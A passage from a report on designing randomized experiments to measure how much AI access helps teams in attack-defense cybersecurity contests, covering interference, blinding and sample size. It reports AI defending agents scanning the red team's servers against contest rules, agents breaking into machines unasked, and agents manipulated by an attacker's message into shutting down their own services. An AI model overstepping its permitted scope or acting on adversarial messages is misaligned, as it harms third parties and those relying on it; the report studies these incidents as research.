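After the national final, Qweary wrote that the gap between attackers with AI and those without it was still growing, but again gave no comparison. The Star's reporting is more useful on how experts worked with the agents. Dan Borges, a security engineer on the red team, had them do a repetitive task on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. One of his agents then installed malicious software on his own computer to study it. Cowen returned from lunch to find that an agent had noticed new software on a blue team's machine and broken in by itself. He and Anderson still gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes. These observations show what skilled people can do with AI. The same agents might help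 a novice less, or do more damage, with no one able to spot their mistakes.

Refusals meant that the attackers did not all get the same help. At the regional, one of Qweary's sessions began to refuse every attack task, even though the contest was authorized. At the national final, Qweary reports, several attackers had similar trouble, most often with a simulated water treatment plant, and Anthropic's systems flagged Qweary's account for possibly violating its terms. How much help attackers got from nominally the same AI could therefore have depended on their targets, accounts and experience with such systems. A trial would have to log every refusal, because a weak result could otherwise mean either that the model was of little use or that it had refused the tasks.

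### A shutdown, a rule violation and leaked chats

On the second day of the 2026 Western regional, one inject required each team to print a message. Claude printed a letter taunting the red team, saying that it never slept and listing the intrusions it had found. The attackers replied with a message suggesting that it look more closely at its own services and files. Soon afterward, another attacker took down Claude's router. When the router came back, the agents began to restore their services but then started shutting them down, apparently to remove what they now took to be the attackers' software. They eventually corrected the mistake, but many services took a long time to recover.

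Qweary, who recommended the reply, blames it for the shutdown. The order of events is consistent with that, but the router failed between the message and the shutdown, which may have contributed. The defending agents in the Hack The Box matches also broke their own services, without anyone deceiving them. Only the agents' logs could show what prompted the shutdown, and Anthropic has not published them.

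People make such mistakes too. The Northeast organizers' slides quote a student who proposed, perhaps as a joke, deleting everything so that the attackers would get nothing. At the national final, one group of attackers posed as the organizers' volunteers and persuaded a student team to hand over a login. These cases show that both students and agents can act against their own interests, but not which do so more often. To find out, organizers would have to send the same false messages to every team and count the harmful responses.

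Claude's agents also started to scan and probe the red team's own servers, which the rules prohibit. The organizers spoke to the team about it, and Claude kept its place on the scoreboard. Under the national rules, a team that attacks a system outside its network faces immediate disqualification, so a student team that did the same might have fared worse. The incident also matters for how evaluators score AI defense, because a defender that retaliates may protect its network better but, outside a contest, could break the law or hit the wrong target.

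One experienced attacker obtained the credentials for the student teams' Claude accounts and read every conversation they had with it during the contest, including their questions about billing. A team's chats are likely to contain its unsolved problems, its plans and perhaps its passwords, so they could be more useful to an attacker than access to any single machine. Qweary does not report how the red team used the chats, and the published results do not show how much the leak harmed the students.

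In a trial, such a leak would count as part of the effect of AI access, since control teams have no chats to leak. Suppose an assistant saves a team 300 points by reducing downtime, but attackers use the team's chats with it to cause a 400-point loss. The uplift is then −100 points, although all the advice may have been good. Experimenters could measure the value of the advice alone by moving the accounts to a protected network. If they left the accounts exposed, they would measure what happened when these particular students used AI under attack.

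## Assigning AI access when teams affect each other's scores

Contest organizers have many results from teams with and without AI, but the teams usually chose their own group. The largest example is NeuroGrid, a puzzle-style contest held in November 2025. Its organizer, Hack The Box, calls it the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind in *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, but does not describe any random assignment.

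The headline ratio of 3.2 between AI and human solve rates depends partly on Hack The Box's decision to calculate a ratio for each challenge and then average the ratios. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 2% and 0.25% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average to 5, although the AI teams solved only about twice as much overall.

Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Some of those human teams may have looked briefly at one challenge and left. AI teams had to connect an agent to the platform before they could start, which probably put off casual entrants. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing doesn't make the comparison fair either, because AI may be the reason some weak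 teams solved their first challenge.

Differences in skill could produce such a gap even if AI had no effect. Suppose experienced teams solve 12 of the 36 challenges and beginners solve 4, with or without AI. If every AI team is experienced and only half of the human-only teams are, the AI teams average 12 and the human-only teams average 8, so AI seems to have raised performance by 50%. The comparison could also underestimate AI's effect, if pride led more strong players than weak ones to work without it.

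Hack The Box concluded that AI gives elite teams speed more than ability, because the ratio was smaller among the top 5% of each group. But the top 5% of the 120 AI teams is only six teams, chosen by their contest results, and nobody knows how they would have done without AI. It is also unclear whether AI teams were faster across the whole field. According to the briefing, they were 43% faster, but Help Net Security reported that they were marginally slower on average.

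The company's 2026 skills benchmark has a similar problem. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 33 of the top 100 teams had accounts for AI agents. Seventeen of those teams were in the top 25, so 68% of the top 25 had agent accounts, compared with 21% of the other 75. Agents may have lifted teams into the top 25, but strong teams may simply have had the engineers and money to build agents. Help Net Security takes the second view and writes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help.

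The benchmark also lacks a comparison group known to have worked without AI. Hack The Box identified AI use by accounts designated as agents, so a player who consulted a chatbot and submitted the flag personally would count as unaided. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so some teams in the AI group may have had an agent that did nothing. The company includes a caveat about cause, but the heading above it, "AI amplified prepared teams," makes a causal claim.

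Random assignment would deal with self-selection, and in a puzzle contest that might be enough. In a contest with live opponents, a team's score also depends on whether its rivals have AI.

### When a rival's AI changes the score

*Designs for Vaccine Studies* defines "no interference" as the assumption that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and explains that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases. A vaccinated person may be less likely to infect others, so unvaccinated neighbors can benefit too. In a hacking contest, giving one team AI access is more likely to lower other teams' scores than to raise them.

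Suppose that in a match between two equal teams, each normally steals 10 flags from the other. AI helps a team steal 4 more and has no effect on defense. A team's score is the number of flags it steals minus the number it loses.

| Who has AI | Flags stolen by Team 1 | Flags stolen by Team 2 | Net scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| Team 1 only | 14 | 10 | +4 and −4 |
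| Both teams | 14 | 14 | 0 and 0 |

In the mixed match, the teams finish 8 points apart although AI added only 4 flags, because each extra flag counts as both a gain for Team 1 and a loss for Team 2. If both teams have AI, the net scores are the same as if neither did, so AI appears to have no effect. Counting only stolen flags gives the correct gain of 4 flags in both cases.

The usual terms for these comparisons come from a framework that the statisticians Hudgens and Halloran proposed in 2008. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarizes it. Applied to the net scores in this match, the main quantities are:

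- The direct effect changes a team's own access and leaves the rival's alone. For Team 1 it is 4 − 0 = +4.
- The indirect effect changes the rival's access and leaves the team's own alone. For Team 2 it is −4 − 0 = −4.
- The total effect changes both, and here it is 0.

The two teams in a mixed match differ in both their own access and their rival's, so comparing them measures none of these. *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018) warns that this kind of comparison can make a useful vaccine look harmful. If exactly one person in each of many pairs of housemates is vaccinated, every vaccinated person lives with an unvaccinated one, and vice versa. If the vaccine mainly stops people from passing on the disease, the vaccinated housemates may fall ill more often than the unvaccinated ones. In a hacking match, the comparison usually exaggerates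 the benefit instead, because the treated team's gain is the control team's loss.

Larger games have more possible outcomes. With eight teams, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to decide who gets AI, and a team could score differently under each. Researchers usually assume that only the number of treated rivals matters. That leaves 16 cases for each team, which may or may not have AI and may face anywhere from zero to seven rivals who do. This is a strong assumption in a contest, because giving AI to last year's champion will probably affect the other teams more than giving it to a team of beginners.

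### Mixing teams or treating whole games

The simplest design is a mixed free-for-all, in which a random half of the teams in one game gets AI. Suppose eight equal teams each normally steal 10 flags from every rival, and AI lets four of them steal 4 more per rival. On average, the treated teams finish with a net score (flags stolen minus flags lost) of +16 and the controls with −16, a gap of 32. AI added 4 × 7 = 28 stolen flags per treated team, so the gap overstates its effect by only a seventh, whereas in the two-team match the gap was double the true effect. With eight teams, the two groups face almost the same opposition, since a control team has four treated rivals and a treated team has three.

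So a large mixed game can come fairly close to measuring the direct effect. It cannot show how teams would have scored if nobody had AI, because every control team played against four rivals with AI. The experiment itself produced the controls' −16, so a reader who took it for their normal performance would underrate them. The estimate of the direct effect will also be wrong if treated and control teams are attacked differently. For example, everyone may concentrate on the teams without AI if they become known as easy targets.

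Organizers can instead randomize whole games, so that everybody has AI in some games and nobody does in others. This measures the total effect of making a tool available to everyone. Net scores can't measure this effect, because they average zero in every game. Organizers need outcomes that can rise or fall for all teams together, such as flags stolen, the number of separate flaws exploited, or availability.

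Even these outcomes mix attack with defense. Suppose each team in the two-team match steals 10 flags when neither has AI. If AI helps a team steal 4 more flags but also helps its opponent prevent 3 thefts, each team steals 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 flags when both have AI. The total effect is only one flag per team, although AI changed both attack and defense considerably. Assigning AI access by whole game also gives the experimenter only one independent result per game, however many teams take part.

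Two-stage randomization combines the two designs. The experimenter first randomly assigns each game a share of teams to receive AI, such as none, a quarter, half or all, and then randomly picks which teams in that game receive it. The table shows the average net scores this would produce in the eight-team example if AI helps only with attack.

| Teams with AI | Treated teams' average | Control teams' average | Gap |
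|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 | none |
| 2 of 8 | +24 | −8 | 32 |
| 4 of 8 | +16 | −16 | 32 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | none |

The control column shows the indirect effect, which is a loss of 4 points for a control team for each treated rival. The treated column shows how the advantage of having AI shrinks as more rivals get it. A trial that used only one share of treated teams could show neither. For the same reason, an "average effect of AI" from such a trial should be reported with the share used. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) makes this point about the overall effect, which is meaningful only for a particular way of assigning treatment.

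Researchers have run two-stage trials outside computing. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a study in Honduras, randomized villages to different doses and then randomized households within each village, so researchers could compare untreated households in treated villages with households in villages that received nothing. But such trials are rare, and according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, researchers can rarely justify them. A contest version would need many isolated games. If teams told friends in a later game where the flaws were, the games would no longer be separate experiments.

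### Swapping access between matches

In a paired design, two teams play each other twice, and the AI moves from one to the other between matches. Comparing the two results cancels any constant difference in skill. Suppose Team 1 would beat Team 2 by *s* points in net score without AI. Team 1's margin is *s* + 8 when it has AI and *s* − 8 when Team 2 has it. Half the difference between these margins is 8, whatever the value of *s*.

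Swapping access doesn't remove interference, so the result is still 8 instead of 4. Counting stolen flags helps only if AI has no effect on defense. If AI also prevents 3 thefts, Team 1 steals 14 flags when it has AI and 7 when Team 2 has it. Of that 7-flag difference, 4 come from better attack and 3 from better defense. To separate the two effects, the teams would also have to play matches in which neither has AI or both do.

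Teams also carry over what they gained from AI in earlier matches. A team that had AI on Monday may still have the scripts it wrote, a list of likely flaws and some new habits when it plays without AI on Tuesday. This usually makes the measured effect of AI too small. Organizers can use new services for every match and randomize which teams get AI first, but players will still remember the techniques they learned, and longer breaks would not help much. If AI access mainly teaches players things, each team should play only with AI or only without it.

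If one team attacks a network while the other defends it, the teams should swap roles too. Otherwise, the advantage of attacking an easy machine could be mistaken for an advantage from AI.

### Sharing one red team

A trial could use CCDC's arrangement, in which one professional red team attacks all the blue teams, and give AI to a random half of the blue teams. Comparing the two halves would estimate how much AI helps people defend a network against those attackers, but not how much it helps people attack one.

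Because the blue teams share the attackers' time, the experimenter should have the same people attack each team for the same number of hours, taking the teams in random order. Attackers learn as they go and will probably break into the twentieth copy of a network faster than the first. Random order keeps this from always benefiting the same group.

The attackers should also not know which teams have AI, or they may try harder against those teams to prove a point. They may find out anyway. A team that closes twelve security holes in the first three minutes probably didn't do it by hand, and the all-AI team at the 2026 Western regional printed a letter boasting that it never slept. To check whether the blinding held, the experimenter can ask attackers to guess each team's group. With 20 teams, attackers guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that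 high suggests the blinding failed.

For this test, attackers' guesses about which teams had AI are more informative after the first few minutes than at the end of the game, though they have less to go on then. By the end, attackers may guess that the best-defended teams had AI, and if AI helps, they will often be right without having seen any sign of it.

### Frozen opponents and the Tularosa study

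Organizers can remove interference by giving each team its own copy of the game and a frozen opponent, which is an attacker or defender whose behavior they fixed in advance. For example, a script might try the same ten exploits at the same minutes against every team. One team's AI then cannot affect another team's score, so the indirect effect is zero and the difference between treated and control averages again measures uplift.

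However, uplift measured against one script may not carry over to a human opponent. If the script always tries the upload page at minute 15, patching the page at minute 16 instead of minute 14 makes a team look far worse. A scripted attacker also won't change its plan when a team blocks it. Using several different scripts would make the result less dependent on one schedule. An AI agent could be a more flexible opponent, but the same model with the same instructions can act differently from run to run, so freezing its setup wouldn't guarantee the same moves each time.

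The nearest precedent is *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether deception protects a network against professional attackers. Each participant attacked their own copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For some, the network also contained 50 decoys, fake machines that answered scans like real ones but that nobody could break into. Some participants with decoys and some without were warned that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups.

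*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) tested attackers against a network with no human defenders, which made it a very passive frozen opponent. The analysis covered 123 of the 139 participants, with 28 to 35 in each group. Participants who had neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits, compared with 1.9 for those who had both. These counts are self-reported, but network records also showed fewer attempts on real machines when there were decoys. The researchers tested many outcomes and left out comparisons between individual groups that were not significant, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single result.

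The organizers put much of their effort into keeping participants from influencing each other. Participants signed agreements not to discuss the task, even with each other, and worked in private cubicles with a supervisor in the room. The organizers gave everyone the same tools and tried to schedule people from the same group together, so that nobody would overhear a warning meant for someone else.

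If everyone in a session has the same condition and the session starts late, the delay looks like an effect of the condition. This nearly happened when one session of ten people started late, and the researchers excluded all ten. A trial of AI access would face the same choice between mixed sessions, where a control participant can see a neighbor's chat window, and separate sessions, where a problem on one day can distort the results. With only a few sessions, putting the groups in separate rooms on the same day would be better than either.

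The Tularosa participants worked alone, although they were used to working in groups of two or three, because the researchers preferred a larger sample to a more realistic one. The researchers also left out flags, which would have changed what the attackers tried to do. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2019) argue in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* that ordinary hacking contests are not sufficient for measuring human performance and that controlled experiments are worth the trouble. The Tularosa study supports their argument, but it also shows that such experiments are expensive. Participants had only one day on each network, which the researchers call a monetary necessity.

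### Building first and breaking later

Another way to limit interference is to have people defend and attack at different times. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, describe a contest that works like this. It has three phases of about two weeks each:

1. In the build phase, teams write a program to the same specification, such as a bank server and a cash machine that communicate securely. Automated tests score it for correctness and speed.
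2. In the break phase, teams study the source code of other teams' programs and submit tests that expose flaws. The contest software checks most of these tests automatically.
3. In the fix phase, builders repair the flaws. If one repair fixes several reported flaws, they count as one.

Builders and breakers have separate scores and prizes. A security flaw is worth four times as much as an ordinary error, and breakers who find the same flaw split the points. Each breaker sees the programs in a different random order, so that they do not all examine the same ones first and ignore the rest.

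Parker and colleagues ran three such contests with 156 teams in total, and they call the contest a "quasi-controlled experiment." Programs written in C or C++ were 11 times more likely to have a reported security flaw than programs in a statically typed safe language (one that prevents many memory errors automatically). But the teams chose their own languages, just as teams at NeuroGrid chose whether to use AI, so both comparisons could reflect differences between the teams.

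Random assignment would turn a contest with separate building and breaking phases into a proper experiment. The organizers could give AI to a random half of the builders, lock the finished programs, and then give AI to a random half of the breakers. Since a locked program cannot change in response to an attack, every breaker faces the same targets. The experimenter could measure AI's effect on building by comparing how many flaws unaided breakers find in AI-assisted and unaided programs, and its effect on breaking by comparing how many flaws AI-assisted and unaided breakers find in the same programs.

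The contest's own points would not be a good measure, because each team's score still depends partly on how other teams perform. A control team that alone finds a 100-point flaw earns 100 points, but it earns only 20 for the same work if four teams with AI also find the flaw. The speed tests have a similar problem, since they score each program by where it falls between the slowest and the fastest. If the slowest program takes 10 seconds, the fastest takes 2 and a control team's takes 4, the control team gets (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 75% of the points. If a team with AI then writes a program that takes 1 second, the control team drops to 67%.

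A trial should use the number of distinct flaws and the running times themselves. Counting distinct flaws takes some work. In one contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and the software rejected 15,314 of them. The builders' repairs showed that 2,252 of the rest exposed at most 375 distinct flaws. One full-time organizer and two part-time judges managed the whole contest. But builders with no chance of a prize often skip the fix phase, so duplicate tests against their programs remain in the count. The trial's organizers should pay builders to finish the fix phase or sort the duplicates themselves.

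Separate phases also remove much of what makes attack-defense games interesting. Teams don't have to notice an intruder, repair a service while customers are using it, or decide whether an attack is worth revealing. The design measures how well people write secure programs and find flaws in them, but testing defense under pressure requires someone to be attacking at the time.

### AI for the attacker, the defender or both

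With live opponents, the most useful design assigns AI access separately to attackers and defenders. Each match has one attacker and one defender, and a coin flip for each decides whether that side gets AI. The table gives invented break-in rates for the four resulting kinds of match.

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | Y₀₀ = 40% | Y₀₁ = 10% |
| Attacker with AI | Y₁₀ = 60% | Y₁₁ = 20% |

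In each symbol, the first number shows whether the attacker has AI and the second whether the defender does. The attacker's gain is then

gain against a defender without AI = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ = 60 − 40 = 20 points

gain against a defender with AI = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ = 20 − 10 = 10 points

The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = 10 − 20 = −10 points

A negative interaction means that AI adds less to an attack when the defender has it too. In the same table, giving defenders AI cuts the break-in rate by 30 percentage points against unaided attackers (from 40% to 10%) and by 40 points against attackers with AI (from 60% to 20%). If both sides get AI, the rate falls from 40% to 20%, so in this example AI favors defenders overall, even though it helps attackers against both kinds of defender.

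The interaction between the attacker's AI and the defender's AI depends on the scale. AI raises the attacker's success rate from 40% to 60% against a defender without AI, and from 10% to 20% against a defender with it. The second gain is smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Both measures are valid, and percentage points suit someone counting expected break-ins, but an experimenter should choose one measure before seeing the data and publish all four rates.

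The Tularosa study had the same structure, with decoys and warnings in place of the two kinds of AI access. One of its measures was the average number of alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue against real machines. Without decoys, the warning made almost no difference (3.87 alerts without it and 3.82 with it). With decoys, the average was 2.90 without the warning and 0.87 with it. The interaction is (0.87 − 2.90) − (3.82 − 3.87), or about −2 alerts. Testing the warning only on networks without decoys would have made it look useless. Any single interaction in a study of this size is uncertain.

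Economists use similar designs for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers affect each other. *Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) gives an example with four buyers and eight sellers, in which two buyers and four sellers receive the treatment. In a hacking contest with the same design, four attackers would each attack eight defended networks. This would give 32 matches, eight for each combination of attacker and defender with or without AI access, and would be far cheaper than recruiting a new pair of teams for each match.

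That paper's vocabulary is harder to apply here. Its "direct effect" is the contrast that this section calls the interaction, because it isolates what happens only when both the buyer and the seller receive the treatment. Its "spillovers" are the changes when only one side does. In a hacking match, an attacker's AI works whether or not the defender has any, so the attacker's uplift against an unaided defender is what a marketplace economist would call a buyer spillover.

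Reusing the same attackers brings back some interference. *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024) points out that untreated pairs may stop being comparable when their members also interact with treated partners. An attacker without AI who has just spent a day losing to AI-assisted defenders may be tired or may have learned a lot. Attackers who can divide their time freely may also give up on hard networks and spend longer on easy ones. Fixed time slots and a random order would limit both problems.

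Ordinary attack-defense matches can fill the same table, because each team attacks and defends at once. A match gives two results for Y₀₀ if neither team has AI and two for Y₁₁ if both do. If only one team has AI, its attack gives a result for Y₁₀ and the other team's attack gives one for Y₀₁. In the flag example where AI adds 4 thefts and prevents 3, Y₀₀ is 10, Y₁₀ is 14, Y₀₁ is 7 and Y₁₁ is 11, so the interaction is zero.

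A team with AI can move people between tasks. If an agent takes over the patching, two more players can attack, and the team's attack improves even though the attackers don't use AI. The experimenter could limit the AI to one role, which shows what it contributes there, or let teams use it as they like, which is closer to how people will use it. For questions about misuse, it makes more sense to give AI to dedicated attackers and record what they do against defenders with and without AI.

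### Leaks, blinding and the unit of assignment

All of these designs assume that control teams really go without AI. In 2026 that is hard to enforce, since most players carry a chatbot in their pockets. Some treated players will also ignore the assistant. If nothing else goes wrong, the measured difference is

measured difference = true effect × (share of treated teams using AI − share of controls using AI)

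If AI use adds 4 flags to a team's score, and 90% of treated teams and 20% of control teams use it, the trial would measure a difference of 4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.8 flags. Supervised rooms and filtered internet access would help limit AI use among control teams, and asking players afterward, with a promise not to penalize honest answers, would help measure it. Analysts should still compare the groups as randomly assigned, because moving control teams that used AI into the AI group would reintroduce self-selection.

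Control teams can also benefit from AI by copying a treated team's exploits from network traffic. Suppose a treated team steals 4 flags with an exploit its AI wrote, and a control team copies the exploit and steals 3. The gap in stolen flags shrinks from 4 to 1, although the AI was responsible for all 7. Analysts can account for copying by recording who used each exploit first and measuring how long each team takes to steal a flag with an attack that nobody had yet used against that team. Encrypting the traffic would prevent copying, but it would also remove evidence that defenders normally use.

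The 2026 Western regional suggests that AI advice can also reach control teams through leaked chats. A control team that reads a rival's AI chats loses its value as a control.

Players will know whether they have AI, so a trial cannot blind them, and their expectations can change how hard they try. In the campus contest, Tang and colleagues found that players had overestimated how much AI would improve their results. A control team that shares this belief may give up early or try harder to prove it wrong. Separate prizes for the two groups would give controls a reason to keep trying. Giving controls an older or weaker model would make it harder for players to tell which group they are in, but the trial would then measure the gain from using a better model instead of the gain from having AI at all.

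The experimenter can still blind nearly everyone else. Opponents do not need to know who has AI, and judges can grade incident reports without team names. Blind grading matters most for injects and reports, because AI-written text is often easy to recognize and some judges will dislike it. An editor could put all reports into the same format before grading, though this might remove real differences in quality.

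Finally, the experimenter has to decide whether to assign AI to teams or to individuals. With eight teams of four, assigning it to individuals gives 32 participants to compare instead of eight teams, but teammates share what they learn. If two members of a team have an assistant, the other two will soon ask them to put questions to it, and whoever submits a flag will get the credit for it. A comparison between teammates would then mostly measure who submitted the flags.

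Individual assignment works when people compete alone, as they did in the Tularosa study. In team contests, organizers should assign AI access to whole teams. Sharing among teammates then becomes part of the measured effect, as it would be in a real security department or criminal group. To keep the groups balanced with so few teams, organizers can pair teams with similar past results and flip a coin to decide which team in each pair gets AI. Paired teams should not play in the same match unless the design calls for it, because their scores would then move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to skill.

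## How much results vary and what enough games would cost

Random assignment makes a comparison fair on average, but luck can still decide any one game. A trial with too few games may miss a real benefit from AI or show one that does not exist. The number of games needed depends on how much results vary for reasons other than AI.

### Where the variation comes from

Teams differ in skill, sometimes greatly. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists scores from 10 to 393 points for the seven finalists in a 2025 contest for automated systems that find and patch software flaws. In a trial with few teams, most of the strong ones may land in the same group by chance.

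Results also depend on the services, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. In the 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran between AI teams, attackers succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts on machines with a command injection flaw, which lets an outsider run commands. They succeeded in none of 4 attempts on machines with flawed database queries. With so few attempts, part of this gap may be luck.

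A team's score also depends on its opponents. In two-team matches, a team that draws the strongest rival will score less than an equally good team that draws a beginner. If all the teams play in the same game, they face nearly the same rivals, but one very strong or disruptive team can affect everyone's score.

An early lead can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in score. Suppose two equal teams play the 60-minute game for one machine, and each breaks in after either 15 or 25 minutes, with equal probability. If the teams share control once both are in, luck produces a gap of 0 or 10 points. If the first team inside locks the other out, the gap is always 35 or 45 points. If AI then cuts one team's break-in time by ten minutes, that team's average lead grows by 10 points in the shared game and about 39 in the lockout game. The lockout rule therefore multiplies the effect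 of AI by about four but the random variation by six, so a trial needs more than twice as many games to detect the effect.

Checkers can be wrong. Errors that take the same number of points from every team don't affect comparisons between teams, but errors that depend on what a team has done can bias them. For example, a checker that looks for the exact wording of an old error page will fail a team that rewrote the page while fixing it. Teams that patch more, perhaps because they have AI, would then lose more points. On Anglicus, one of the machines in the 23 matches, the two teams together earned only 40 of 400 availability points, although neither had patched anything and no intruder had got in. The agents may have broken the services in some other way, or the machine or its checks may have been faulty.

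Finally, an AI model can behave differently each time it tries the same task. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), each model made the same attack 100 times. GPT-4o-mini broke into all three of the target's services in 56 runs and used 98 different strategies. At that success rate, two copies of the model would get different results about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs, and an outage at its provider cut short the other 39. An outage on the day of a contest would affect every treated team at once, so adding teams to the game would not average out its effect.

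Totals over many tasks vary less than single results. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had an agent try twice to reproduce each of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 on the first pass and 52 on the second, although the result changed for 18 of the flaws. Short series are much less reliable. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would show a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time.

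### Thousands of checks, few independent results

A game with eight teams, five services and 100 ticks produces 4,000 availability checks, but treating them as 4,000 separate results would be misleading. If a team breaks its shop service at tick 61 and never repairs it, the checker records 40 failures for one mistake. A team with one working exploit can also steal a flag from the same victim in every remaining tick.

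Teams in the same game also have similar results, because they share the services, the rivals and any faults in the infrastructure. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of results in each group, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 when results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 when all results within a group are identical. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information.

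For example, suppose organizers run five games with 20 teams each, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 100 teams provide as much information as about 21 independent teams. Doubling the number of teams in each game raises that equivalent only to 23, and adding more teams to the same five games could never raise it above 25. Doubling the number of games instead raises it to 42.

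The same formula applies to ticks. If the checks on one team's service have a correlation of 0.9, then 100 of them carry about as much information as 1.1 independent checks. Treating them as independent would make the standard error more than nine times too small. (Checks close together are usually more alike than checks far apart, so a single value of *r* is a simplification.)

The design effect of 4.8 applies when the experimenter gives AI to every team in some games and to none in others, or wants to know how an average team performs. If half the teams in every game have AI, anything that raises or lowers all the scores in a game cancels out of the comparison. With *r* at 0.2, the 100 teams would then give about as much precision as 125 independent teams. Mixed games would therefore cost less for the same precision, but they measure a different effect of AI than whole-game assignment does.

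### Noise between identical AI teams

The 23 matches between AI teams are a rare chance to measure noise in a live contest. In each match, both teams ran the same model with the same setup, so any difference in their scores should come from luck or unintended differences in conditions. Balassone and colleagues published every score but did not analyze the matches this way, so the figures below are new calculations from their table.

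The difference between the two teams' total scores had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 62 points, where a user flag was worth 100. One match, the 350–100 win on Jayne, accounted for about 73% of the sum of the squared score differences. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about 30. An estimate that depends so heavily on one match could easily be half or twice the true value.

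Of the four machines that appeared twice, three gave a different result the second time:

| Machine | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Juggler | 200–200, draw | 171–200, Team 2 won |
| Circus | 200–142, Team 1 won | 171–200, Team 2 won |
| Opera | 200–200, draw | 200–200, draw |
| Illogical | 100–100, draw | 0–50, Team 2 won |

If the machine didn't affect who won, we would expect about two of the four to give different results, so three is not surprising.

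The machine seems to have had much more influence on how many points both teams lost. The two teams' availability points in the same match had a correlation of about 0.78. This gives a design effect of 1.78 for two teams, so the 46 availability scores contain about as much information as 26 independent ones. But the correlation also makes it easier to compare the teams, because most of the machine's difficulty cancels out when both play on it. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the difference between their scores is less than a quarter of what it would be if each team had drawn its own machine.

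The teams also differed in availability by more than luck easily explains. Team 2 averaged 170 availability points and Team 1 averaged 149. Team 2 scored higher in 11 of the 12 matches where their scores differed. Two equal teams would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. This figure deserves some caution because the pattern was found by looking through the table. But the difference may be real, since Team 1's agents also took in 36% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and agents that do more may break more.

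If organizers had always given the better AI to Team 2, they could have mistaken this 21-point gap for an effect of the AI. Organizers should therefore run some matches under the same conditions for both teams before the real trial. If one team kept winning these matches, that would point to a fault in the setup.

### From noise to a number of matches

Experimenters usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they assume. For a series of matches between a team with AI and a team without it, a standard approximation is

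matches needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

With a standard deviation of 62 points, detecting an average difference of 25 points takes about 49 matches. A team would gain that much on average from one extra user flag every four matches. Detecting half that difference, 12.5 points, takes four times as many matches, or about 196. Scoring flags stolen minus flags lost does not reduce the number of matches needed, because it doubles both the average difference and the standard deviation.

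If the trial counts only wins, it needs more matches. If AI teams win 70% of the matches that have a winner, compared with 50% if AI has no effect, detecting the difference takes about 47 such matches. In the published table, 52% of matches were draws, so the organizers would have to run about 98 matches in total. Draws were almost as common in the matches between different models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues reported. If every intrusion had earned a user flag, there would have been fewer draws, and the organizers would need only 72 matches.

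These numbers are for two copies of a fairly weak attacker. If the standard deviation were 30, as it is without the match on Jayne, 11 matches would be enough to detect a difference of 25 points. But stronger players could make the scores vary more. If each team had an independent 50% chance of capturing both flags, for 300 points, and otherwise captured nothing, the standard deviation from attack points alone would be 212, and the trial would need about 565 matches. A pilot with the actual players and services is the only safe way to choose between such figures.

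Human teams will probably need more than 49 matches, because they differ in skill while the AI teams were copies of each other. If skill adds a standard deviation of 80 points to the score difference between two randomly chosen teams, the requirement rises to about 129 matches. People also get tired, learn from one match to the next and sometimes fail to turn up. But human teams might draw less often, which would help a trial that counts wins.

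### Getting more information from each match

A skill test before the trial can remove some of the variation between teams. If test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with contest scores, adjusting for them cuts the variance by 0.7², or 49%. The seven finalists in DARPA's contest had an average score of 175 and a standard deviation of 119. With that much variation, a trial would need about 181 teams in each group to detect a 20% improvement. Adjusting for a skill test with a correlation of 0.7 would reduce this to about 92. Players should take the test without AI, before anyone knows who will get it in the trial.

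Crossover matches, in which AI moves from one team to the other, can reduce the number of matches needed even further. In the example where skill raised the requirement from 49 matches to 129, about 25 pairs of teams playing two matches each would be enough. Swapping sides as well costs almost nothing and would have protected a trial from whatever favored Team 2. However, repeated matches require new services, which add to the fixed cost.

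Experimenters can also combine results from teams that have met different opponents. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings. It gives each team a strength *s* and assumes that

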